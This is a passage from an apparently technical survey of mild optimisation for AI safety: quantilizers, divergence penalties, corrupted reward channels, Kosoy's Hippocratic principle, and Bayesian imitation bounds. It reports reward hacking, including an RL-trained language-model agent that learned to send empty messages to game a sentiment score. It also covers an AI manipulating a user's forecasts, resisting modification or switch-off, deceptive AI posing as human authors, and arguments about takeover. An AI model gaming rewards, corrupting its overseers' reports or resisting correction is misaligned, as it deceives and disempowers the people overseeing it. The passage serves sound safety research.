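| Weight of the penalty (β) | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the margin of error. χPO does better when training runs longer or the penalty is weak. It mainly protects against bad settings, since in these tests it did not produce a clearly better model than well-tuned DPO.

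### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The last of the four limits is the weakest. If U and V have correlation r under the baseline, a tilt of size t towards higher U changes the expected true reward by t × r × (V's standard deviation). When r is positive, the expected true reward rises, however large individual hidden losses may be. The correlation is always positive if the hidden reward has a smaller standard deviation than U, so an owner who can use the third row of the table can also use the fourth.

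Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, extend this to larger departures. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a baseline policy, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy until the true reward falls below the baseline's. Let G be the agent's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations of U. The agent's lead over the baseline, in standard deviations of V, is then at least

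(G − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to limit how much the agent can gain from the part of U that V does not explain, which has a variance of 1 − r² under the baseline. The resulting bound is not the tightest possible. Splitting V into a part that U explains and a remainder gives a lead of at least rG − √((1 − r²)(χ² − G²)), which is positive for exactly the same policies as the first bound.

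A quantilizer has χ² = 1/q − 1, so the formula shows how good a proxy has to be for each q. The table assumes the human's scores are normally distributed.

| q | Gain in U (standard deviations) | √χ² | Correlation needed for a guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.95 | 0.96 |

The owner still needs to know r, and can get its sign wrong if disasters are rare. The trader's profit and true reward agree exactly in every month without a crash, so an owner who has not seen a crash would measure a correlation of 1. With crashes included, the correlation is −0.83. A tilt of t = 0.1 would almost double the frequency of crashes and lower the true reward from 2.0 to about 0.7.

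Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings where the proxy correlates with the true reward under the baseline policy, but maximising the proxy is harmful. In the traffic simulator, for instance, a few automated cars can raise the average speed on the motorway by blocking the slip roads. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. "KL on actions" penalises changes in how the agent acts in each situation, and "χ² on situations and actions" also penalises changes in how often it reaches each situation.

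| Setting | Baseline policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
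| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty beat the baseline policy in all five settings, and in insulin dosing it recovered most of the gain available from training on the true reward. Applying the penalty to situations as well as actions made more difference than replacing KL with χ². For the chatbot, the two columns differ only in the choice of divergence, and their results are within the margin of error. In the pandemic setting, a KL penalty on situations alone did best, at −10.24.

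These results are somewhat optimistic, because each figure uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. An owner who can't see the true reward can't choose the weight that way. The gains also don't show that the guarantee was positive in these settings. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which a policy improves on the baseline by both rewards, yet no policy has a guaranteed lead above zero.

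Their counterexample works because the agent controls its actions but not the situations it starts in. The same restriction can make a departure harmful even when the correlation is high. Suppose good and bad months are equally common, and the trader acts cautiously in half of the good months and half of the bad ones.

| Month and action | Probability under D | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good month, cautious | 0.25 | 10 | 10 |
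| Good month, aggressive | 0.25 | 12 | 8 |
| Bad month, cautious | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad month, aggressive | 0.25 | 2 | −2 |

The correlation between U and V is 0.92, but only because both are higher in good months. Within any month, acting aggressively raises the proxy by 2 and lowers the true reward by 2. An agent that always acts aggressively therefore gets 1 point more proxy reward than the trader and 1 point less true reward. The tilt that is sure to help would make good months more common, which the agent cannot do.

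## Sequences of decisions: how small departures add up

The bounds so far cover a single draw from the human's behaviour. Most jobs require many decisions, and small departures at each one can add up to a very large one.

Suppose an agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.5, so that its density ratio at each step is at most 2. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the density ratios multiply, and the agent can be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as the human to carry out a particular sequence. An agent that quantilizes once over whole sequences, with q = 0.1, is at most 10 times as likely as the human to carry out any one of them.

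Suppose the trader tosses a coin every month to decide whether to add to a position or leave it alone. Each addition earns one point of profit. Ten additions in a row make the position so large that selling it crashes the market. In the table, k is her expected hidden loss over all ten months, and there are no hidden gains.

| Policy | Average profit | Chance of ten additions | Largest expected hidden loss |
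|---|---|---|---|
| The trader | 5 | 0.1% | k |
| Quantilizing each month, q = 0.79 | 6.3 | 1% | 10k |
| Quantilizing once, q = 0.1 | 7.7 | 1% | 10k |
| Quantilizing each month, q = 0.5 | 10 | 100% | 1,024k |

Each month, the agent in the last row takes only actions that the trader takes half the time, yet it always causes the crash. The agent in the second row also chooses monthly and stays within the limit of 10k, but it earns less than an agent that chooses once. To keep that limit, the monthly q has to get closer to 1 as the job gets longer. Even at q = 0.99, a thousand steps allow a factor of about 23,000.

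The factor of 1,024 matters only if the hidden loss can depend on a combination of steps. Taylor also considered a series of independent games, in which both the proxy reward and the hidden loss are sums over the games. If the trader's expected hidden loss is k/10 each month and depends only on what she does that month, an agent with q = 0.5 has an expected hidden loss of at most 2k/10 a month, or 2k over the ten months.

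### What it costs to choose only once

Quantilizing over whole courses of action requires much more planning. If the trader watches the market, a course of action has to include her response to everything the market might do. Suppose the market rises or falls before each of her ten decisions. She then has to plan a choice for each of 2,046 possible market histories, which gives about 10⁶¹⁶ different plans.

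An agent can sample plans without listing them all, but it has to score each one over many possible markets, which requires a model of the market and of what the trader would do ten months from now. It can't just simulate the trader many times and pick the most profitable histories, because some of those were profitable only through luck, which the agent can't reproduce.

The agent also has to follow the plan it sampled. The plan may respond to news in the ways the trader might have, but the agent can't stop halfway and quantilize again without loosening the bound. Quantilizing a second time at q = 0.1 would raise the largest possible density ratio from 10 to 100.

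### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, found a compromise between the two methods for a finite Markov decision process (MDP). A finite MDP is a standard model of sequential decisions with finitely many states and actions. Each state has a reward, and the current state and chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state.

Kosoy assumes that the hidden loss has the same form as the proxy reward, so each state carries an unknown penalty of zero or more. The only other restriction is that the penalty under a reference policy, such as the human's, averages at most k over time, with later steps usually counting for less. A policy is "quantilal" relative to the reference policy if it has the highest guaranteed value of proxy reward minus penalty.

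The worst case has a familiar form. Let Z_S(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, and Z_D(s) the share that the human spends there. The guarantee is

E_S[U] − k × max over s of Z_S(s)/Z_D(s).

This is the one-shot quantilizer's worst case, except that the density ratio now compares time spent in states. If the state records how many additions the trader has made, an agent that always adds has a ratio of 1,024 for the state with ten additions. The full ratio enters the formula, even though each action was ordinary. But a sequence of actions that the human would almost never follow adds no risk if the agent spends its time in states she often visits.

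A quantilal policy is generally not a "top fraction" of anything, because the agent can't divide its time among states however it likes. Suppose the trader either holds an index fund for a month, earning 1, or spends a month on research, earning nothing, and then invests for a month, earning 4. She spends half her months on the fund and a quarter each on research and investing, so she averages 1.5. If the agent could skip the research months and keep the others in proportion, it would average 2 with a highest ratio of only 4/3, which beats imitation for any k below 1.5. But it can't invest without doing the research. Its best available departure is to alternate between research and investing, which also averages 2 but has a highest ratio of 2, so it beats imitation only if k is below 0.5.

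Kosoy proved that quantilal policies share several convenient properties with ordinary optimal ones:

- A quantilal policy always exists, and some quantilal policy needs to know only the time and the current state.
- If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the agent doesn't need to know the time either.
- If the reference policy also depends only on the current state, the guarantee converges as that fraction approaches 1.

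The last result means that the guarantee per step stays bounded as the horizon grows, whereas it deteriorates without limit when density ratios multiply. Unlike ordinary optimal policies, however, quantilal policies usually have to randomise. They also depend on where the task starts, because this affects which states the human visits and so how large a penalty each state might carry.

Computing the guarantee is a linear programming problem, which takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Kosoy first gave a method that approximates the policy by solving such problems repeatedly, and later noted that the policy can also be computed exactly in polynomial time. In one formulation, the unknowns are the share of time the agent spends on each action in each state, and the highest ratio r. The shares must be consistent with the transition probabilities, and the agent's share of time in any state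 can be at most r times the human's. The agent then maximises expected proxy reward minus kr.

This is quick only if there are few states. When harm depends on the whole history, each history must be a separate state, and thirty yes-or-no decisions produce more than two billion histories. Kosoy's theorems also assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and that there are no hidden gains. If a designer left the size of the position out of the state, the guarantee would not cover the crash.

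### When some states report false rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives a bound for a different kind of sequential problem. The agent sees a reward between 0 and 1 in every state, but in some "corrupt" states that reward is false. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

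If any state could be corrupt in any way, no agent could do well. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret would then be at least half that of the worst policy. For their positive result they assume that the number of corrupt states has a known limit, and that the environment is easy in three respects:

- The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
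- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For any level between 0 and 1, the share of states with a true reward below that level is no greater than the level itself, so at least a tenth of the states are worth 0.9 or more.

The agent wanders at random until it has seen every state. It then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays. With the best threshold, its long-run average regret per step is at most

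1 − (1 − √(corrupt states / all states))².

If 100 of 10,000 states are corrupt, the square root of the corrupt fraction is 0.1 and the best threshold is 0.9. At least 1,000 states have a true reward of 0.9 or more, and at most 100 corrupt states can falsely appear to. The agent picks a state that truly meets the threshold with probability at least 0.9, so its average reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and its regret is at most 0.19. An agent that maximised the observed reward could have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions.

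Making corrupt states a hundred times rarer lowers the regret bound only about tenfold. With one corrupt state in 10,000, the bound is still 0.02.

Regret here is measured against the best policy, and the problem involves no human. It still has the structure of a one-shot quantilizer whose baseline picks states uniformly at random. A random state is corrupt with probability 0.01, and keeping only the best tenth of states can raise this at most tenfold. The bound doesn't compound over time because the agent's only choice that matters is where to stay.

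An agent's losses depend on what it randomises over. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with two states, one worth slightly less than 1 and the other apparently worth 1 but really worth nothing. Only one of the many available actions leads to the state with real value. Agents that use common methods of adding some randomness to their choice of action end up in the worthless state nearly all the time. The quantilizing agent randomises over states instead, giving each the same chance, and loses only about half the available reward.

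The bound depends heavily on how the designer divides the world into states. The shower might be one state among thousands, but corruption looks much more common if every position in the shower counts separately. A human baseline would avoid this problem, since the probability that a person stands in the shower doesn't depend on how finely the designer divides it.

The assumption about traps is the hardest to accept outside a toy problem, because an agent that has to visit every state will also visit the disastrous ones. According to the paper itself, its assumptions about movement typically fail in practice.

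### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021 Kosoy proposed the "Hippocratic principle", a standard for AI systems that applies throughout a task. It requires that an AI not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. If a user can either run a Hippocratic AI she already has or keep thinking about other designs, the principle implies that running the AI is at least as good.

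In the formal version, the AI is uncertain which "universe" it is in. Each universe specifies how the world works, how the user behaves and what she values. Let T be any event that marks when to measure the outcome, and let V(T) be the value of the situation at that point to the user. For every such T, the AI must satisfy

E over universes [ max(0, E_user[V(T)] − E_AI[V(T)]) ] ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number. The inner difference is the AI's regret against the user acting alone.

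Taking the maximum with zero means that a gain in one universe can't offset a loss in another. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the AI beats the user by 10 in the first and falls short by 1 in the second. Its average lead is 4.5, but its expected shortfall is 0.5, which fails the test if ε is 0.1. The principle is still less strict than guaranteeing an improvement against an adversary, because it weights each universe's shortfall by its probability. It therefore requires someone to supply reasonable probabilities.

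Because the condition must hold for every T, the AI cannot leave the user worse off for a year with the promise of making up for it later. Kosoy agreed that this resembles Turner's non-obstruction. She said a Hippocratic AI must be non-obstructive continuously, for every combination of goals and beliefs the user might plausibly have, so that turning it off would never be an improvement.

An AI can satisfy the principle trivially by always handing control to the user. To be useful, it has to find departures from her policy that it can show are safe.

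### Short manoeuvres scored by the user's forecast

Kosoy's example of how to do this is "Hippocratic timeline-driven learning". The user has a task at which she will either succeed or fail. She and the AI share the same controls, such as a keyboard. She regularly reports a timeline, which gives her estimates of the probability that she will have succeeded or failed by each future date if she carries on alone. The AI learns to predict both her behaviour and her reports.

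The obvious danger is that the AI will raise the reported chance of success without raising the real one, either by manipulating the user or by tampering with the channel through which she reports. Kosoy calls this corruption and counts it as a failure of the task. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The AI considers what the user might do over a short period, such as the next hour, after which her own policy would resume.
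2. It ranks these possibilities by the chance of eventual success that she would report at the end of the period.
3. It picks one at random from the top fraction q and carries it out.
4. If her new forecast still makes failure in the near future unlikely, the AI can begin another manoeuvre.

If the user's own policy would corrupt the forecast with probability δ during the hour, the AI does so with probability at most δ/q. This is the quantilizer bound again, but here the user can estimate an upper limit on δ. Corruption counts as failure, so if she is well calibrated, δ is no higher than her estimate of her chance of failing within the hour. The owner in the one-shot problem had no comparable way to find k.

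Suppose the user reports a 30% chance of eventual success and a 1% chance of failing within the next hour. With q = 0.2, the chance of corruption is at most 5%. In the worst case, every corrupted possibility has a forecast of certain success and ranks first, so corrupted forecasts make up 5% of the selection and honest ones make up the rest. The true chance of success is then 0.95 times the average honest forecast in the selection. If that average is 40%, the manoeuvre raises the user's chance of success from 30% to 38%. It is worthwhile if the average is above about 32%. With q = 0.02, half the selection could be corrupt, and the honest forecasts would have to average more than 60% for the manoeuvre to be worthwhile.

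The manoeuvres have to be short because people mostly want help with tasks they expect to fail at. This user gives herself a 70% chance of failing eventually, so her report is consistent with corruption in up to 70% of cases over the whole task. With any q of 0.7 or less, the selected forecasts might then all be corrupted. Another researcher missed this point in an early summary of the protocol, which assumed a user who was 99% confident of eventual success, and later marked the summary as not quite right. The corrected version assumes a 99% chance of not failing within the next hour, which is a reasonable belief even about a very hard task.

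Density ratios still multiply from one manoeuvre to the next. Ten manoeuvres at q = 0.2 can make a particular sequence almost ten million times as likely as it would be for the user alone. But each new forecast gives the AI a new bound on the risk of the next step, so it no longer relies on what the user believed at the start. If she continues to put the chance of failure at 1% an hour, the probability of corruption over ten manoeuvres is at most about 40%. The protocol accepts this large risk only because the expected improvement from each manoeuvre must more than outweigh the risk it adds.

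The trader's forecasts limit the growth of her position only if she understands the danger. If she does, she reports worse prospects as the position approaches the size that would cause a crash, and further additions no longer rank near the top. Otherwise, she continues to report good prospects and the AI continues to add to the position.

Kosoy offers this protocol as proof that a Hippocratic AI can do better than handing over control. She defines such an AI as one that maximises the user's expected utility subject to the principle, and another strategy might do this better than quantilizing. For example, an AI that assumed the user was roughly rational could learn more from the user's behaviour. The protocol can only do things that the user might plausibly do herself, which Kosoy calls the price of safety.

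She also thinks the principle helps make sense of corrigibility, which usually means that an AI doesn't resist its designers' attempts to modify it. Designers who expect to make mistakes that ruin the AI's goals might equally make mistakes that ruin its corrigibility, so they have to say which parts of the design they trust. Under the Hippocratic principle, they trust the AI's information about the user's policy and preferences, though this information may be incomplete. Resisting a beneficial modification would leave the user worse off, so the AI could resist only if it were highly confident that doing so was harmless. Under the timeline protocol, it would also need a way of resisting that resembled ordinary human behaviour and ended with a favourable report from the user.

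### What if the user misjudges the position?

One critic doubted that an AI could get superhuman results by moving only through situations that humans recognise as good. Chess programs beat people partly by playing moves that many people consider bad. The critic conceded that a program might beat every player in some group while making only moves that the group approved of. But the players might approve of a move for the wrong reasons and repeatedly find that it worked out better than they could explain. He suspected that in chess, people misjudge a very large share of the moves that both they and the computer rank highest.

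Kosoy replied that a user deciding whether to run an AI can only go by their own beliefs. She thought the user can trust a more capable system because it has information the user lacks. A player who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game knows that it is good, even if they can't see why. In chess, the protocol would repeatedly steer towards positions that the user rates highly but would need luck to reach alone. It would play much better than the user, though worse than an unconstrained program. Kosoy accepted that such an AI might not be able to compete with an unconstrained one whose goals were bad, but thought it might be good enough.

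A user who underrates a brilliant sacrifice prevents the AI from playing it and misses some of the possible improvement. If she overrates a losing position, the AI steers her into it, and the principle does not protect her because it measures harm by her own beliefs.

The same critic's second objection concerns the most worrying form of the compounding problem, in which steps look human but serve another end. Suppose a powerful AI concludes that by far the best thing to do is turn off the stars and save their energy until the universe is colder. No human would simply do this. But the AI could evaluate each ordinary action by how much it advances the plan, and quantilizing at every step would gradually lead it to carry the plan out.

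Kosoy answered that the AI aims each manoeuvre only at the user's evaluation at the end of that manoeuvre, and never plots a course towards a distant goal in human-looking steps. The critic agreed that he had misunderstood and withdrew the example, but remarked that the protocol then relies heavily on the user's estimates. That seems right, because only these forecasts stop the density ratios from compounding into harm. An error that the user makes consistently would therefore accumulate over the manoeuvres, just as a hidden loss does.

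The AI's own predictions are the other weak point. The proof depends on a limit to how wrong they can be, and another critic questioned whether a safe system could predict well enough. The critic argued that an AI can't foresee where a researcher's next idea will lead unless it has already had the idea. The critic believes this requires a system that actively pursues better understanding, and that such a system could come to resist being switched off because this would interrupt the pursuit. Kosoy maintains that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep learning, must satisfy some regret bound of the usual kind, but concedes that nobody can yet state the bound for deep learning or how quickly its errors shrink. Until someone can, a designer has no figure for the prediction error to compare with the gain from a manoeuvre.

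## When the human baseline has to be learned from data

The bounds so far compare the agent with the human's true probabilities. A real agent has only a model of them, M, trained on examples of what she did. It quantilizes relative to M, so its density ratio against the human is a product of two ratios:

S(a)/D(a) = S(a)/M(a) × M(a)/D(a).

The designer can limit S(a)/M(a) by choosing q, but no one chooses M(a)/D(a), which measures how far the model overestimates an action's probability. Suppose the trader would falsify her accounts once in a billion months, and the model assigns this a probability of one in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer built on the model may falsify them with probability one in 100, which is ten million times the trader's own rate. With the true baseline, the factor would be at most 100. At k = 2, the adversary can attach a hidden loss of two billion to this action, so the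 agent's expected hidden loss could reach 20 million, compared with a bound of 200 for a quantilizer built on the true baseline.

If the model never gives an action more than C times the human's probability, the quantilizer's density ratio relative to the human is at most C/q. If there are also no hidden gains, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most Ck/q. Underestimating an action's probability only makes the agent use that action less.

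### Training checks the wrong ratio

An imitator usually learns by raising the probability it gives to the actions in the human's record. This minimises KL(D‖M), which is an average over what the human does. The loss is therefore large if the model gives a low probability to something she does often, but it barely rises if the model gives a little probability to something she never does. In the example, the misplaced 10⁻⁴ raises the average log loss by about 0.0001 nats. Held-out data are unlikely to reveal the error either, since the owner would have to watch for a billion months to expect a single case.

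*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small average error in the model of the human doesn't guarantee that an agent close to the model is close to the human. The agent and the human can each have a small KL divergence from the model while the agent's KL divergence from the human, KL(S‖D), is infinite. The proof uses one action that the human never takes but to which the model gives a small probability. An agent that copies the model exactly gives that action the same small probability, which makes KL(S‖D) infinite.

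The paper, published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, is about chatbots that start from a model that predicts human text and are trained for reward under a KL penalty or limit. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derive in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a penalty of weight β reweights the model's probabilities by exp(U/β).

An action with zero probability under the model therefore keeps zero probability, but one with a small positive probability can become common. Suppose falsifying the accounts scores 10β more than every other action, and the other actions all score the same. The multiplier is then e¹⁰, about 22,000. The agent falsifies the accounts in 69% of months if it starts from the model's probability of 10⁻⁴, whereas it would do so in about two months out of 100,000 if it started from the trader's true probability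 of 10⁻⁹.

Some training methods lack even this anchor. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* points out that some methods penalize distance from the policy just before the latest update. Many small updates can then add up to a large departure from the original model.

### What a Bayesian imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal learner to see whether better training would help. Their Bayesian imitator starts with a very large set of hypotheses about the human's policy, each a computer program. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count as more plausible. The imitator shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the human's past actions well, and predicts her next action by taking the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

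Interest rates might fall below zero for the first time after the imitator has watched the trader for ten years. One hypothesis is that the trader will trade as she always has. Another is that she trades as she always has until rates fall below zero, and from then on does whatever maximises profit. The two hypotheses made identical predictions for ten years, so the data can't have changed their relative weights. The profit-maximising hypothesis has less weight only because its program is longer.

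The main theorem turns this into a bound. Let Δ be the number of additional bits needed to describe the proxy reward, the unprecedented event, and a search for a policy that scores above some target. The target can be any value below the best achievable score. Every hypothesis then has a twin that agrees with it until the event and afterwards follows the policy found by the search. Each twin has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original, so together the twins hold at least that share of the total. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimising policy gives it, and

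KL(optimising policy ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ × log 2 ≈ 0.69Δ nats.

(The theorem as printed divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying. With natural logarithms this makes the printed bound about twice as loose, but still true.)

If Δ were 20 bits, a limit of 14 nats over the agent's whole remaining life would permit near-perfect optimisation of the proxy. A working search program surely takes more than 20 bits, and probably hundreds, so a tight enough limit can still constrain the agent. But Δ doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life or depend on how cautious the human was. A designer who allows 0.01 nats per action has allowed 1,000 nats after 100,000 actions. Copying the imitator uses none of the limit, so the agent can also behave normally until something unprecedented happens and then switch to optimising the proxy.

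More training data helps very little. As the data grows, it includes more simple events, so the next unprecedented event is slightly harder to describe. But some simple event has nearly always yet to happen, such as reaching a timestep with a very round number. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They note that developers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, since new road conditions keep turning up however large the dataset.

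The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy fits within the KL limit. It does not show that such a policy would be harmful or that a practical training method would find it. For the premise that it would be harmful, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that a very capable agent could best secure its reward by taking control of how people award it.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

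Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in a real system, using the open language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Mixtral was also the baseline that the agent had to stay close to. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (word fragments).

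The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a stronger penalty stopped it from learning at all. The researchers instead gave the agent a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to collect much less reward.

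With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't force this outcome, but it used nearly all its budget trying and had moderate success.

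Most of the agent's divergence from the baseline came in the first few turns. After several silent exchanges, the baseline itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the divergence limit, agents with a 10-nat limit sent empty messages about as often as before, and agents with a 20-nat limit sent them more often. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a long conversation will look normal.

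GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised policy, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Less optimised policy judged better | Less optimised policy judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
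| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The experiment supports part of the theory. A predictive model allows simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and an optimiser finds it. However, silence is simple whether or not it is optimal, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that optimal policies have short descriptions.

It also doesn't cleanly separate errors in the model from the weakness of KL limits in general. Even with an exact baseline, a budget of 20 nats allows anything a human would do once in 485 million conversations, and a budget of 10 nats allows anything a human would do once in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so they infer that the model overestimates silence. That seems likely, but nobody counted how many of the training conversations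 have such a teacher.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

The Bayesian imitator averages its hypotheses' predictions, so it gives an action some probability if even one hypothesis does. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) replaces the average with a minimum. Its imitator ranks the hypotheses by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number set by the designer. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the human to choose.

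Suppose two hypotheses about the trader remain, of which the first happens to be true.

| Action | True hypothesis | Other hypothesis | Imitator chooses it unaided | Total, including the trader's choices when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.500 |
| Research and pick stocks | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.440 |
| Make one large bet | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.059 |
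| Set off a crash | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Ask the trader | | | 0.10 | |

As long as the true hypothesis remains in the set, the imitator never chooses an action unaided more often than the human would. This limits M(a)/D(a) to C = 1, which ordinary training does not guarantee. A quantilizer built on these minimums chooses each action at most 1/q times as often as the human, so the original bound holds again. Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that, likewise, a policy within a given KL divergence of the cautious imitator is also within that divergence of the human. They describe the change as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

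The true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. This requires the true hypothesis to be among the hypotheses to begin with, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. They also have no general advice on how to estimate w, which the designer has to do to choose α.

A small α makes the imitator safer but also makes it ask more. Its requests for help do become rarer, since the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite, at most

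(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The constants are enormous. With four actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the limit is about 10¹⁶, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step of any practical run. The imitator asked far less often than that in a toy example, where it chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, it asked 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

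In long tasks, one mistake can put an imitator in a situation where it has no examples to follow. Ross and Bagnell showed earlier that an imitator that errs at a rate ε in the situations the human encounters can accumulate errors in proportion to T²ε over T steps. Most theory assumes that the task restarts after each attempt, so the imitator can practise recovering. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also address this problem, but without needing restarts. If an event is impossible under the human's policy, it remains impossible under the imitator's as long as the true hypothesis is in the set. The guarantee is much weaker for events that are merely rare, because the bound shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability.

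Nobody can yet run this imitator on a realistic task. Computing it exactly is infeasible, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse a small ensemble of networks as a substitute where catastrophe is possible, since the ensemble might miss the hypothesis that matters. The imitator is also limited by the human it imitates. One commenter argued that people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even when they would not have taken the steps that led to it. An agent confined to what the human might do would have to ask about such steps or give them up. The researchers accept this and claim only "decently-superhuman performance". Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to make an agent similarly wary of novel schemes by changing its beliefs about reward so that it treats a very large loss as possible.

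### Who wrote the baseline?

A model can predict its training data perfectly and still be the wrong baseline, because the bound requires a human baseline whose average hidden loss is known to be small. A model trained on internet text learns to imitate everyone who wrote it. Developers can prompt it for the work of a good and capable person, but it may then produce the work of someone who only believes they are good.

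Selecting for high scores makes this worse. Suppose a designer wants a plan for a new drug. With mild selection, the model writes what a good biologist might write on a good day. With stronger selection, it has to imitate biologists more able than any who exist. At some point the most likely author of a plan that good is no longer a person, and might instead be a deceptive AI system posing as a biologist.

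Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the author being a deceptive AI. A deceptive AI writes a top-scoring plan half the time, and a human does so once in a million attempts. At q = 0.01, deceptive authors write at most 1% of the selected plans. At a q of about 1 in 20,000, which keeps only the top-scoring plans, they write 98%. The quantilizer bound holds in both cases, because it only limits harm to at most 1/q times the harm already in the baseline.

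Defenders of quantilizers answer that the method was meant to be safer than an unrestricted optimiser when the baseline is actually safe and mild selection is enough. They say it was never meant to make a generative model safer.

### Short programs as a baseline

The guarantee depends heavily on the baseline being human. Suppose an agent instead quantilizes over random strategies written as computer code, so that a strategy n bits long has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. With q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ, the agent does about as well as a perfect optimiser restricted to n-bit strategies, because the best such strategy makes up about that fraction of the baseline and the agent selects nothing worse. Nearly all random strategies are useless, so the designer needs a tiny q for the agent to do anything useful. One critic concluded that quantilizers had failed, since a perfect optimiser is still dangerous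 when its strategies are limited to a certain number of bits.

The argument holds for a random baseline but not for a human one. If people steering a robot by joystick make coffee half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts will succeed every time. In the critic's comparison, this quantilizer is an optimiser that can choose only among four human attempts, which takes two bits. A random baseline would need a vastly smaller q, because almost every random set of motor commands fails to make coffee.

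A Bayesian imitator in an unprecedented situation falls between the two. It may put most of its weight on human-like behaviour, but the twins in the theorem are short programs, and strong enough optimisation selects them.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter, who helped prove that theorem, also argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that imitation itself is not the danger. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, they note, and very few who did would then accept human extinction, so a system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. They argue that an advanced imitator should be a good one, so the burden of proof is on anyone who expects it to fail in this way.

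One critic replied that the record contains no data on what people do with such power, because nobody has had it, and that some would surely use it to subjugate everyone else. This objection weakens the argument about control more than the argument about extinction. It also assumes that an imitator would gain such power, which a defender thought unlikely because there would probably be many imitators, none of which would become all-powerful overnight.

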